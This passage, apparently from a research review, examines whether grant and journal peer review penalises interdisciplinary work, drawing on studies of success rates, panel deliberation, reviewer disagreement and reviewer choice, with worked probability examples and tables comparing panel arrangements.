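This study provides the most direct evidence of bias of any discussed here because it compares the grades with citations to the same work. However, it covered only six units in one country, and citations are an imperfect guide to quality, especially between fields with different citation habits. It does show how a fixed list that suits one discipline can produce lower scores even when no reviewer is prejudiced.

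There was little evidence about reviewers at that time. Rafols and colleagues describe a 1985 study by Porter and Rossini of 257 reviews of 38 projects at the US National Science Foundation. Projects that were more interdisciplinary tended to get lower grades, but the correlation was 0.29, so interdisciplinarity accounted for only about 8% of the variation in grades. A 2001 study of 185 Dutch physics programmes found no bias.

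### Whether lower success means bias

A gap in success rates can't by itself show that reviewers were unfair. In the Australian Research Council's 2024 round of Discovery Projects, 26.9% of proposals involving a member of the council's College of Experts won funding, compared with 15.1% of the rest. That gap is twice as large as the one between the narrowest and broadest proposals in Bromham's study. The council attributes the difference in its success rates to the members' stronger research records, but favouritism could also explain it.

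The same two possibilities apply to hybrid work. Xiang and colleagues take a distinction from research on products that belong to more than one category, such as films that mix genres. A penalty is score bias if it arises because the audience doubts the maker's expertise or doesn't know which standards to apply, but not if the producer has made something worse by spreading limited time and skill over several categories.

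If scores follow a bell curve and the same pass mark applies to everyone, the Australian drop in success rate from 20.5% to 14.7% corresponds to a shift of about 0.22 standard deviations. On a ten-point scale where scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, that is a third of a point. The gap could arise because reviewers unfairly took off a third of a point or because the proposals were a third of a point worse. A difference this small would be hard to notice in any single review, but its relative effect grows with competition. The same shift would cut success from 50% to 41% in a generous scheme, a relative loss of 18%, and from 5% to 3% in a very selective one, a loss of nearly 40%.

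Reviewer disagreement alone is a poor explanation for the lower success rate of hybrid proposals. If reviewers disagreed more about these proposals but gave them the same scores on average, the proposals' mean scores would be more spread out. When fewer than half of all proposals win, a wider spread puts more of them above the pass mark, so hybrid proposals would succeed more often. Disagreement would lower their success rate only if the method of combining scores penalised it, as using only the lowest score does, or if a panel favoured proposals that nobody objected to.

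A better test is to see how the work turns out. If reviewers hold interdisciplinary proposals to a higher standard, those that only just win should do better afterwards than disciplinary proposals that only just win. What evidence there is points both ways:

- Sun and colleagues compared 958 matched pairs of researchers and found that the interdisciplinary ones received fewer citations per grant, by about 3.4 percentile points. That is the opposite of what a higher standard would predict. However, they counted citations for only five years, and some studies find that interdisciplinary work gains recognition more slowly.
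- An article in Information Matters describes a study in which interdisciplinary papers generally gained more citations over a decade than comparable papers from one discipline, but not in physics or chemistry.
- Park, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Interdisciplinary Papers Supported by Disciplinary Grants Garner Deep and Broad Scientific Impact*, also report a favourable result, for papers that had the backing of disciplinary grants.

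All three studies compare work that had already won funding or reached publication, and none separately examines work that scored near the pass mark. An average can mislead because a few outstanding projects, which any reviewer would have funded, may account for most of the citations. Interdisciplinary papers may also receive more citations simply because more than one field can cite them.

These comparisons don't show how rejected work would have turned out. This is very hard to learn for grants, since unfunded projects often don't happen. It is easier for journals, because rejected papers can be published elsewhere, as many in Xiang and colleagues' sample were. A researcher could check whether the rejected papers on broad topics later did better than those on narrow ones. If they did, that would suggest the journals had been too hard on them, although the comparison would still leave out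 rejected papers that were never published.

On the present evidence, operators shouldn't add a fixed bonus to the scores of hybrid work. The Australian gap might reflect bias, differences in quality, or both, and in a scheme like COST there may be nothing to correct. Operators would do better to look for a gap in their own results, using the same measure of breadth each year. If they find one, they can have judges who know all the fields involved rescore a sample of the affected work, then compare the scores.

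| Study | Outcome measured | Direction for interdisciplinary work | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bromham and colleagues | Funding of 18,476 Australian proposals | Lower | 20.5% at IDD 0, 14.7% at IDD 1 |
| Senate Education and Employment Committee | Success of proposals that applicants marked as interdisciplinary, 2017 | Very slightly lower | 18.5%, against 18.7% for all proposals |
| Seeber and colleagues | Reviewers' scores for 1,928 COST proposals | No clear difference | Negligible, not significant |
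| Xiang and colleagues, topic | Acceptance of 128,950 journal papers | Lower | −1.2 points per standard deviation |
| Xiang and colleagues, references | Acceptance of the same papers | Higher | +0.9 points per standard deviation |
| Sun and colleagues, funding | Grants to 709 matched pairs of UK researchers, 2011–2018 | Higher | +0.23 grants; grant value +3.35 percentile points |
| Sun and colleagues, citations | Citations per grant for 958 matched pairs | Lower | About −3.4 percentile points |
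| Rafols and colleagues | Journal grades of six UK research units | Lower | Business schools led on journal grades; citations did not support the lead |

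## Why specialist reviewers disagree about hybrid work, and what that costs

Success rates don't show how reviewers reach their scores. Researchers who have sat in on grant panels, or interviewed their members, describe specialists who judge the part of a hybrid proposal that they know and hedge about the rest. There is little direct evidence that this makes reviewers disagree more about hybrid proposals than about others, and the best available test found no clear sign that they do. But reviewers disagree a great deal about grant proposals of every kind, and under some ways of combining their scores, that disagreement hurts hybrid proposals more than others.

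### Judging the familiar half

In *Partial and particularistic*, Oxley (2025) used observations of grant panels and interviews with panellists to explore why interdisciplinary proposals do worse. Oxley works for the Research Council of Norway, one of the funders in the study. Oxley's (2026) slides on how experts assess applications, *Hvordan jobber fageksperter med vurdering av søknader*, report data from 81 panels in nine funding calls and from 94 interviews. The slides cover three papers, so the one on interdisciplinarity may rest on only part of this material.

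Oxley found that reviewers tend to assess the elements of a project that match their own expertise and give little credit for its potential as a whole or for what it offers other fields. One panellist at NordForsk, a Nordic research funder, hesitated to give the top mark to a proposal that was half in an unfamiliar domain: "you put it in between, and this results in an average score."

This habit can lower the scores of good hybrid work even if every reviewer is honest and competent. Suppose a project's quality is the average of its medical and legal halves, and each specialist scores the familiar half correctly but gives the other a cautious 5 out of 10.

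| Medical / legal quality | Correct score | Doctor's score | Lawyer's score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 / 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 / 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 2 / 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The excellent project loses two points, and both reviewers agree on the wrong score. Even a perfect project would get only 7.5. Adding more doctors and lawyers wouldn't help, because they would all hedge the same way. Agreement among specialists therefore doesn't prove that they have scored a hybrid proposal correctly.

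Oxley also reports cognitive particularism, a tendency to favour work that resembles one's own field, methods or school. One panellist thought that none of the large interdisciplinary projects in a Norwegian scheme had won funding. The panellist didn't know whether the panel or the proposals were to blame, but "couldn't find them interesting". Remarks like this show that such reactions occur but not how common they are, and Oxley describes the analysis as exploratory. COST, the European scheme without disciplinary panels, showed no clear penalty, which suggests that reviewers don't hedge this heavily everywhere.

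### Breadth against rigour

Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow (2006), in *Beyond blind faith*, asked panellists what makes a good interdisciplinary proposal. They carried out 81 interviews about 12 panels in five American fellowship competitions in the humanities and social sciences. Of these, 66 were with 49 panellists, some interviewed twice, and 15 with programme officers and panel chairs.

The panellists wanted breadth and originality, but also depth and rigour, which are hard to combine in one short proposal. They called projects "fast and loose" if the applicants borrowed another field's vocabulary without really using its theories. An art historian said that when students follow advice to combine art history with anthropology, traditional art historians regard them as closet anthropologists, and anthropologists don't take them seriously because their framework comes from the fine arts.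 Two specialists can therefore reject the same proposal for opposite reasons, each applying their own field's normal standard.

Panels coped with these differences through informal rules. Members deferred to whoever knew most about a topic and judged each proposal by the standards of the applicant's discipline. One historian wanted to contest a colleague's verdict on a Russian topic, but gave way when the colleague pointed out that eleven books on it already existed in Russian. Deference like this can stop a panel from rewarding a project that only looks new. It also means that several scores given after a discussion may reflect one person's opinion, so averaging them removes less noise than averaging the same number of independent scores.

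Deference works less well if nobody is an expert on the whole proposal. Nearly all the proposals that Lamont and colleagues studied borrowed from other disciplines, but each still had a home discipline, whose representative could take the lead. A project that combines two disciplines equally has two such representatives, and it may be that neither knows whether the parts fit together. Panellists who lacked expertise often relied on personal taste. One who loved modern dance favoured a project about dance, and another who had played elite tennis at school favoured one about sport.

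Many of these panellists said they were harder on proposals from their own field than on others, which seems to conflict with cognitive particularism. Oxley notes that earlier research is divided on this. One possible explanation is that Lamont's panellists were mostly comparing whole proposals from different disciplines. With a hybrid proposal, each specialist could be strict about the familiar half and cautious about the other, and both responses would count against the applicant.

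Every panellist in Lamont's study believed the outcome was fair, but interviews can't establish that it was. The team also had no disciplinary panels for comparison, because the US National Science Foundation refused them access to its own.

### What discussion does to the scores

A meeting should help with hybrid work, since a doctor can explain the medical half to a lawyer. Oxley (2025), in *Meetings that matter*, found that panels can improve on a simple average of separate reviews. Panellists prepare more carefully if they expect to defend their scores to colleagues, and discussion lets them pool their knowledge and correct mistakes. In one exchange, a panellist accepted that the reasoning behind a score of 4 had been wrong and offered to raise it to 6.

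Discussion can also reinforce the reviewers' initial tendencies. Oxley identifies anchoring as one mechanism, in which the first scores pull the final score towards them. One panellist recalled that reviewers often said a proposal was outside their area and that colleagues could disregard their mark, but averaging all the marks was still easiest.

Another mechanism is group polarisation, in which a group that leans one way before a discussion leans further that way afterwards. On a Norwegian social science panel, scores for one very interdisciplinary proposal ranged from 4 to 6. A critic argued that plenty of other money was available for COVID research, an objection unrelated to the proposal's quality. The panellist who had given it straight sixes then called it "a science project in a social science wrapper" and said the scores should reflect this.

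Lack of time makes these problems worse. A member of one NordForsk panel urged colleagues to speed up and offered to lower a project's interdisciplinarity score from 6 to 4 because the project had been hard to follow. The others agreed and the panel moved on.

A different NordForsk panel corrected for disciplinary bias instead. External reviewers had strongly criticised a proposal's scientific quality. Two panellists replied that these reviewers had each judged it from within a single discipline, and that explaining how the disciplines fitted together had left the proposal less room for detail on each one. One member had suggested a 5 and another a 7, and they settled on slightly more than 6. The proposal might have done much worse if no panellist had questioned the external scores.

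Panellists also tend to give more weight to a proposal's faults than to its potential, according to *Understanding conservatism in grant peer review* (Oxley, 2025), which draws on 75 panels and 82 interviewees. Instructions that reserve the top score for a faultless proposal strengthen this tendency, as do low success rates, which lead panellists to see their job as eliminating applications. The study is about novel research in general, but fault-finding could be especially harmful to hybrid work, since specialists from each field can find something to criticise.

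### Reviews from different fields

Reviewers' habits vary by field, which makes their reports hard to compare even before a panel meets. Müller, Okasa and colleagues (2025), in *Gender and Discipline Shape Length, Content and Tone of Grant Peer Review*, used trained classifiers to sort 1.3 million sentences from 39,280 reports to the Swiss National Science Foundation. Reports averaged 573 words for mathematics proposals and 1,117 for art and design. In the average mathematics report, 52.5% of sentences were positive, compared with 37.9% in epidemiology and preventive medicine. Negative sentences made up 11.1% of the average report in mathematics and 22.1% in social and political sciences.

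Differences in tone between fields could easily mislead anyone who judges proposals by the tone of their reviews. After adjusting for characteristics of the applicants, reviewers and proposals, Müller and colleagues found that the share of positive sentences was 4.65 percentage points higher in reports on mathematics, natural science and technology than in reports on the life sciences. An extra grade point from the reviewer was associated with an increase of 9.6 percentage points, so the gap between fields is about equal to half a grade. An LLM judge that summarises reviews from several fields would need to allow for this gap.

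Reviewers in different fields also concentrate on different criteria. The applicant's track record took up 25.6% of sentences in mathematics reports but 17.6% in social and political sciences. Epidemiologists devoted 11.8% of their sentences to whether the methods were suitable, while reviewers in historical and religious studies devoted less than 5.5%.

Reviewers who agree on the score for every criterion can still reach different totals if they weight the criteria differently. Suppose two reviewers both give a proposal 9 for methods and 5 for originality. If one puts 70% of the weight on methods and the other 30%, their totals are 7.8 and 6.2. Oxley distinguishes between productive variability, which comes from different professional judgements of the work, and unproductive variability, which comes from, for example, using the criteria and the scale differently. A funder can remove the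 gap in this example by collecting a separate score for each criterion and setting the weights itself.

Müller and colleagues say their results raise concerns about comparing reviews on multidisciplinary panels. However, they couldn't examine whether the differences affected panel discussions or funding. They also compared disciplines rather than comparing hybrid proposals with others.

### Whether hybrid proposals get noisier scores

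Any extra disagreement about hybrid work would add to a normal level that is already high. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. About a quarter of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between proposals (an intraclass correlation of 0.259). The rest came from differences between reviewers of the same proposal.

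Averaging several ratings gives a more reliable result. If ρ is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of the mean of k ratings is

ρ_M = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The Austrian fund used an average of 2.82 reviewers per proposal, which gives the mean scores a reliability of 0.50, so half of the variation in those scores reflects differences between proposals that reviewers in general would recognise. Raising the reliability to 0.80 would take 11 or 12 reviewers.

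*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes modest agreement between reviewers as typical of grant review across disciplines, schemes and countries, and points out that this limits how closely any AI judge can match human scores. If the reviewers' mean score has a reliability of 0.50, even a judge that perfectly measured what reviewers have in common would correlate with that score at only about 0.7, the square root of 0.50.

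Reviewers can disagree this much even within a single discipline. Astronomers reviewing proposals for the ALMA telescope each rank a set of ten. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) reports that about 26% of proposals received both the best and the worst possible rank from different reviewers. If ten reviewers had ranked each proposal at random, about 41% would have. The astronomers agreed more than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin. A large gap between two specialists' scores for a hybrid proposal is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the proposal's breadth caused the disagreement.

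The most direct test of extra noise is *Does reviewing experience reduce disagreement in proposals evaluation?* (Seeber, Vlegels and colleagues, 2021). The team studied more than 52,000 proposals to the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (MSCA), an EU programme for researchers' training and mobility, and 1,939 proposals to COST. Three reviewers normally scored each proposal independently, and the team measured how far each score lay from the proposal's mean.

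They gave three reasons to expect more disagreement about interdisciplinary proposals:

- The reviewers are more likely to come from different backgrounds.
- A reviewer who lacks part of the necessary expertise may give a score that is largely due to chance.
- Such proposals are harder to explain and justify.

The paper concludes that interdisciplinary proposals were not more contested on any of several measures, including the one Bromham's team used in Australia. But a sentence in its results section contradicts this, stating that "one of the schemes showed a significant effect" without naming the scheme or giving the direction of the effect. "One" may be a misprint for "none", which would fit the conclusion. The published models leave interdisciplinarity out, because the data were missing for about a fifth of MSCA proposals or slightly more.

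The main measure of breadth was also coarse, counting only combinations of broad areas such as chemistry and life sciences. At least half of the proposals in every scheme fell within one area. With so many proposals, the study would probably have detected a large increase in disagreement, but it can't rule out more noise for unusual combinations.

Comparisons between the schemes suggest that differences between professions may contribute more to reviewer disagreement than differences between disciplines. Reviewers disagreed by an average of 8.7 points out of 100 on proposals to an MSCA scheme for staff exchanges, which brings together academic and non-academic partners. The average was 7.1 for the doctoral networks scheme, although its proposals were almost equally broad. The schemes also differ in other ways, so this is only a hint, but it's relevant to work that combines professions, such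 as medical practice and law.

Experience had a clearer effect. For every 20 proposals that reviewers had assessed in earlier calls of the same MSCA scheme, they disagreed with the mean by about 0.3 to 0.9 points less, depending on the scheme. Experience of other schemes made little or no difference. Some of this may be conformity rather than better judgement, since reviewers do well on this measure by staying close to their colleagues. But a funder who recruits newcomers to assess an unusual combination of fields may get noisier scores simply because those reviewers are new to the scheme.

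Another EU study, *Unravelling the panel contribution upon peer review evaluation* (Baimpos, Dittel and Borissov, 2020), measured agreement among remote experts in FET-Open, a scheme for highly interdisciplinary proposals. It found that a later panel of experts with more general knowledge contributed significantly to identifying the best proposals. Because the scheme was built around interdisciplinary proposals, it has no ordinary disciplinary group to compare with when judging how much the experts agreed.

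Reviewer agreement is hard to compare across groups of proposals because different measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Seeber's team found the widest disagreement in the social sciences and humanities, while Mutz and colleagues found that reliability was higher in the humanities than in most other areas. Both findings can be true, because reliability depends on how much the proposals differ from each other as well as on how much the reviewers differ.

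For the same reason, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, urge caution about a study that found zero reliability among reviewers of top-quality proposals. If proposals are nearly equal in quality, even small errors can outweigh the differences between them. A funder that compares hybrid proposals with others should therefore report not only reliability but also how widely reviewers' scores for the same proposal vary.

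### When every specialist must agree

Normal levels of disagreement are especially harmful to hybrid work if every specialist has a veto. Suppose that each specialist passes a sound proposal with probability 0.8, and that their verdicts are independent. Two specialists both pass it with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and three with probability 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. A sound project that needs approval from three fields therefore fails about half the time.

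Verdicts are rarely independent. A clearly written proposal may please everyone, and a confusing one may irritate everyone. If r is the correlation between two specialists' verdicts, the chance that both pass the proposal is

0.64 + 0.16r

This gives 72% at a correlation of 0.5 and 80% if the specialists always agree. Suppose three specialists share one verdict half the time and decide independently the other half, which also gives a correlation of 0.5 between any two. The chance that all three approve is then 66%.

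The correlation can also be negative. If an applicant has only two pages, every paragraph that satisfies the doctor leaves less space for the lawyer's concerns, so a proposal that satisfies one is more likely to disappoint the other. In the worst case, the chance that both approve falls to 60%.

A veto rule puts hybrid proposals at a disadvantage if they need more approvals than disciplinary proposals, or if specialists from different fields agree less often than specialists from the same field. Requiring three approvals doesn't by itself disadvantage hybrid work if disciplinary proposals need three as well. For sound work to have an 80% chance of getting all three approvals, each specialist, judging independently, would have to pass it 93% of the time.

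A veto stops bad work. If each specialist passes a seriously flawed proposal with probability 0.3, three independent specialists all pass it less than 3% of the time. This may justify a veto where a mistake in any one part could do great harm. In a grant competition, where a mistake usually means a disappointing project, requiring only two of the three to approve may be better. That rule passes the sound proposal 90% of the time and the flawed one 22% of the time.

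Some evaluators may unintentionally give each reviewer a partial veto. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) examined reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. Among papers with an average score above 6, the rejected ones had more variable scores than the accepted ones, which the study interprets as a sign that one very negative review can override several good ones. Part of this pattern may arise simply because papers with averages near the top of the scale have little room for variation and are very likely to be accepted. Among papers averaging below 5, the accepted ones had more variable scores, so an enthusiastic reviewer can sometimes rescue a paper too.

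### What noise costs good proposals

An evaluator that averages scores avoids the veto problem, but noise still affects who wins. Let a proposal's quality be q, measured in standard deviations from the average, and let its score be q plus a random error with standard deviation s. A cut at 0.84 would select the best 20% of proposals if there were no noise. The chance that a proposal passes is

P(funded) = Φ((q − 0.84) / s)

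where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares a strong proposal (q = 1.5) with an average one (q = 0).

| Noise (s) | Strong proposal funded | Average proposal funded | All proposals funded | Mean quality of funded proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 5% | 23% | 1.19 |
| 1.0 | 75% | 20% | 28% | 0.86 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 29% | 32% | 0.62 |

Doubling the noise from 0.5 to 1.0 raises the strong proposal's chance of rejection from 9% to 25% and makes the average proposal about four times as likely to win. Noise alone therefore hurts the best hybrid work, helps ordinary hybrid work, and raises the overall success rate. An agency that checked only success rates might think it was treating hybrid proposals generously.

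A noise level of 1.0 corresponds to a reliability of 0.50, the same as for mean scores at the Austrian fund, so the middle row is close to ordinary grant review. The last row shows what could happen if scores for hybrid proposals were even noisier, though nobody has established that they are.

These figures assume that hybrid proposals are a small part of a larger competition, so their scores don't move the cutoff. In a scheme reserved for hybrid work, with money for exactly 20% of proposals, the cutoff would rise as noise spread the scores out. As noise increased from 0.5 to 1.0, the strong proposal's chance of funding would fall from 87% to 62%, and the average proposal's would rise from 3% to 12%.

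Hedging by specialists could do more damage than noise. Suppose caution about the unfamiliar half pulls every hybrid proposal's score halfway towards the average, as in the earlier example with the doctor and the lawyer. With noise still at 1.0, the strong proposal's chance of success falls from 75% to 46%, while the average proposal's stays at 20%. The overall success rate of hybrid proposals drops from 28% to 23%, even though their average score is unchanged.

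An agency can look for both problems in its own records. Extra noise would spread the mean scores of hybrid proposals more widely than those of other proposals, while hedging would bunch the hybrid proposals' scores in the middle. The two effects could cancel out, so the agency should also check how much reviewers of the same proposal disagree.

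## Choosing and arranging human reviewers

A funder that wants to judge hybrid proposals better can change who reads them, how those readers work together, or what questions they answer. The best evidence is about the choice of readers. Advice on the other two choices rests mostly on experience, small trials and comparisons between schemes that differ in many ways.

### Who should review

A specialist can review each field, though perhaps none of them can judge how the parts fit together. People who have worked across the fields can, but there may be very few of them for any given combination. Generalists are easier to find but may miss faults that a specialist would catch at once.

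These reviewers differ mainly in how close they are to the proposal's topic. Two large studies of medical research have measured the effect of this closeness, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment inside a real competition for research on endocrine disease at a US medical school. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers, some of whom had never worked on the disease, and randomly assigned each 15 of the 150 proposals. Reviewers worked alone and didn't know who had written the proposals. The team measured how close each proposal was to a reviewer's own work by comparing its subject keywords with those of the reviewer's publications.

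Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals that were closer to their own work. On a ten-point scale, the closest reviewers gave scores 0.86 points lower than the most distant ones, after adjusting for differences between proposals and in reviewers' harshness. The margin of error runs from about 0.2 to 1.5 points. Scores rose steadily with distance, so a proposal would lose about half a point if its reviewers were at the 20th percentile of distance instead of the 80th.

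Boudreau and colleagues think that close experts notice more, and that most of the extra things they notice are faults. Self-interest is a less likely explanation, because a reviewer who wanted to hold back rivals would be especially hard on the very closest work, and the scores for that work were not especially low.

Distant reviewers' scores varied no more than close reviewers' scores. This counts against the idea that people without the right expertise score largely by chance, and also against heavy hedging, which would have bunched the distant reviewers' scores in the middle. However, everyone in the experiment was a medical researcher, so the distances were more like those between subfields of one science than between medicine and law. The result may not hold for more unusual combinations of fields.

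If it does hold, specialists may be more lenient with a hybrid proposal than with one entirely within their field, because they are further from the hybrid. But the experiment also produced some evidence of the opposite effect. The most novel proposals received lower scores from both close and distant reviewers. The team counted a proposal as novel if many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in a published paper, which is one way to describe an unusual combination of topics.

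That finding is much less secure, because researchers can't assign novelty at random. Without statistical controls, the most novel proposals scored only 0.25 points lower than the least novel, which could easily be due to chance. With controls, the gap was 2.67 points, but that estimate comes from 689 reviews, or about 50 proposals' worth, and the model adjusted for individual keywords, which leaves few similar proposals to compare.

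### Why close reviewers can be both harsher and more favourable

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund biomedical research. The reviewers were better informed about projects in their own area, but also favoured them.

*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), an earlier draft of the same study, covers almost 100,000 applications. It treats a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Reviewers tend to cite good researchers, so simply comparing related and unrelated applicants would be misleading. Li instead compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary ones.

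Expertise should help strong applications and hurt weak ones, because related reviewers can tell them apart more easily, whereas favouritism should help both. In the published results, each additional related permanent member raised an application's chance of funding by 0.5 percentage points on average. The strongest quarter of applications gained about 1.7 points, though this figure varied with the measure of quality. The weakest quarter showed no clear change, which suggests that favouritism offset the harm from expertise.

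Using related reviewers had a small net benefit. Excluding them would lower the average quality of funded projects, measured by later citations, by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

The two studies can both be right because they observed different situations. The medical school's reviewers worked alone and scored anonymous text. NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed the applications in a meeting, and the related reviewers had already found the applicant's work worth citing. Li also couldn't see individual scores, because NIH destroyed them after each meeting, so a related reviewer could have scored an application strictly and still persuaded colleagues to fund it.

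The invented scores below show another way to reconcile the findings.

| Reviewer | Strong proposal | Weak proposal | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | 7.0 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| Close, applicant anonymous | 6.2 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Close, adds 1.2 points for a favoured area | 7.4 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

When the applicants are anonymous, the close reviewer scores the two proposals a point lower on average than the distant reviewer does, but separates them more clearly, by 1.8 points instead of 1.4. Favouritism then raises the close reviewer's score for the strong proposal above the distant reviewer's, and raises the score for the weak proposal to match the distant reviewer's. This resembles the pattern at NIH.

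Funders should therefore keep the specialists and, where possible, hide the applicants' names from them. They should also give every proposal in a competition a similar mix of close and distant reviewers. If that is impossible, they can adjust scores for each reviewer's habits and distance from the topic, as Boudreau and colleagues suggest. Each funder would have to estimate the adjustment from its own records, since a figure from one medical school is unlikely to suit a competition that also covers law or history.

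Neither study tested reviewers who had themselves worked across fields, and the case for them rests on experience. In Times Higher Education's *‘Bias’ against interdisciplinary science ‘harms funding chances’* (2025), Josefin Wangel, who co-chairs a working group on assessing transdisciplinary research, argues that panels need such reviewers because others can hardly understand the work's difficulties and potential. Wangel adds that reviewers from a single discipline tend to get stuck on details from their own field. The EU's FET-Open scheme provides some evidence for using generalists, as a later panel with broader knowledge helped to identify the best proposals.

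A reasonable team for a two-field proposal would be one specialist from each field and a third reviewer who has worked across those fields or a similar pair. The specialists would each score the part in their own field, and the third reviewer would score how the parts fit together. On a proposal that combines medicine and law, for example, the doctor would not have to guess at the quality of the legal half.

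### Lead panels and outside referees

The cheapest arrangement is to send a hybrid proposal to one disciplinary panel and ask referees from the other field for written reviews. The reviews supply the knowledge the panel lacks, but the panel may not use it. *How qualitative criteria can improve the assessment process of interdisciplinary research proposals* (Schölvinck, Uygun-Tunç and colleagues, 2024) cites three earlier studies that found outside reviews had little demonstrable effect on the outcome of panel discussions.

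Inviting the outside expert to the meeting doesn't fully solve this. According to Boudreau and colleagues, NIH and the US National Science Foundation often use standing committees organised by topic. In the years Li studied, a typical NIH committee had 15 to 30 permanent members and brought in 10 to 20 temporary ones as needed. The temporary members had scientific qualifications similar to those of the permanent members and voted on every application that reached discussion, but they had less influence.

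Outside experts could also arrive too late to help. Up to three reviewers, mostly permanent members, scored each application before the meeting, and the committee rejected between a third and a half of applications on those scores, without discussion. If the outside expert wasn't one of the three, a hybrid proposal could be rejected before the expert could comment. A funder using this arrangement should make the outside expert one of the initial scorers and require the panel to answer the expert's main points in writing.

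The applicant's choice of committee could also determine which field's standards applied to a hybrid proposal. NIH applicants could suggest a committee and usually got their first choice, but for most of them only one or two committees were scientifically suitable.

### Joint and mixed panels

Having two panels review a proposal gives both fields a real vote, but their verdicts are hard to combine. If both must approve, hybrid work faces the same double veto as with two specialists. If either panel's approval is enough, too much bad work gets through. At the pass rates used earlier (80% for sound proposals, 30% for seriously flawed ones), and assuming independent verdicts, 96% of sound proposals would pass, but so would 51% of flawed ones. Averaging the two panels' scores avoids both extremes but leaves neither panel responsible for judging how the halves fit together. At least one member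 of each panel should meet to discuss the fit before the scores become final.

A standing mixed panel brings together specialists from several fields, so they can explain their parts to each other and gain experience of hybrid work over time. It was the most common approach in a report on Spanish practice to which more than 60 institutions contributed, according to Times Higher Education. The report, from the Spanish branch of CoARA, a coalition for reforming research assessment, recommends training panel members in interdisciplinary assessment and using techniques that help them reach consensus. The popularity of mixed panels isn't evidence that they choose better projects.

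Wangel disputes the advice about consensus, arguing that it tends to reinforce scientific conservatism. A similar concern has come up at the European Research Council (ERC), which gives large grants to individual researchers for ambitious work. Meirmans, de Jong and Paul (2025), in *Making transdisciplinary funding more effective*, cite a 2022 study which found that ERC peer review could favour conservative science because a proposal needed several panel members' backing to succeed. The study also found that some creative and more diverse proposals failed at the first step, when reviewers gave heavy weight to the applicant's record. The ERC adopted broader criteria for judging researchers in 2024, so the second problem may have eased.

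A rule that requires several supporters is particularly hard on hybrid proposals, because if only two panel members understand the combination of fields, the proposal also needs support from members who don't. But a panel can seek consensus on facts without requiring it on scores. For example, members can try to settle whether a method will work on a certain kind of data and still score the project's value differently.

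When panel members see each other's scores also matters. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments with 369 evaluators, some of whom changed their scores after seeing other people's. Evaluators were more likely to lower a score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones. Varying how close the other evaluators were to them intellectually had no measurable effect. On a mixed panel, where each specialist may find a different fault, seeing scores early could lower a good hybrid proposal's score. Members should submit their scores and reasons before seeing anyone else's, and the funder should keep the originals to check how much the meeting changed them.

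### A panel for every combination, or no panels

A funder could go further and set up a panel for each pair of fields. For n fields, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

which is 10 for 5 fields and 190 for 20. Work that spans three fields makes matters worse, since 20 fields form 1,140 different triples. UKRI's pilot used ten paired panels, which is a manageable number, but the approach doesn't extend to a detailed list of fields. If the 899 outlines in the pilot's first round had been spread evenly over 190 panels, each panel would have received fewer than five. A panel that sees so few proposals has little chance to develop a consistent standard.

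The funder needs fewer reviewers if it builds a team for each proposal from a shared pool. Five reviewers in each of 20 fields make a pool of 100 people, which can supply a specialist team for any two or three of those fields. However, the pool may not include anyone who knows a particular combination, and staff have to match reviewers to proposals. The reviewers may also never have worked together.

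Finally, a funder can do without panels and rank all proposals by their reviewers' scores, as in the COST scheme, where interdisciplinary proposals did about as well as others. This prevents disciplinary panels from favoring work at the core of their own fields. But averaging the scores can hide a fault that only one reviewer could see, such as a lawyer's finding that a medical data project would be illegal. Boudreau and colleagues doubt that averaging the scores of many reviewers far from the topic can replace the judgment of an expert close to it. A scheme without panels therefore needs a rule that sends large disagreements to someone who can read the reviewers' reasons.

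| Arrangement | What it fixes | What it leaves | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead panel with outside referees | Adds missing expertise cheaply | The lead panel may ignore it | Studies cited by Schölvinck and colleagues found little effect |
| Joint review by two panels | Gives both fields a vote | Double veto if both must approve; nobody judges the fit | Argument, not a trial |
| Standing mixed panel | Lets specialists explain their parts to each other | Gaps in expertise; pressure to agree | Common in Spain; recommended, not tested |
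| Panel for each pair of fields | Matches expertise to the proposal | Work across three fields; too few proposals per panel | Used in the UKRI pilot |
| No panels | Removes competition with a discipline's core | Nobody reconciles conflicting reviews | COST's results, without a matched comparison |

### Whether separate panels isolate hybrid work

The Spanish report also recommends evaluation structures dedicated to interdisciplinary research. Critics fear that such structures will cut hybrid work off from the disciplines or fund it at a lower standard. However, a separate panel doesn't require a separate formal standard. Until 2018, applicants for individual grants from the Dutch research council, NWO, could choose an interdisciplinary office instead of one of the four disciplinary domains. Schölvinck and colleagues report that the office used the same procedures and criteria as the domains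 and gave no extra credit for interdisciplinarity.

It is harder to establish whether the standard was the same in practice. From 2016 to 2018 the office funded an average of 20.4% of applications for Vidi grants, which are for experienced researchers, and 12.9% for the more senior Vici grants. To judge the standard from these rates, we would need the corresponding rates for the disciplinary domains. Even then, the sample would be small. The 21 Vidi awards imply about 100 applications, which gives the success rate a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points either way, larger than the gap between the narrowest and broadest Australian proposals.

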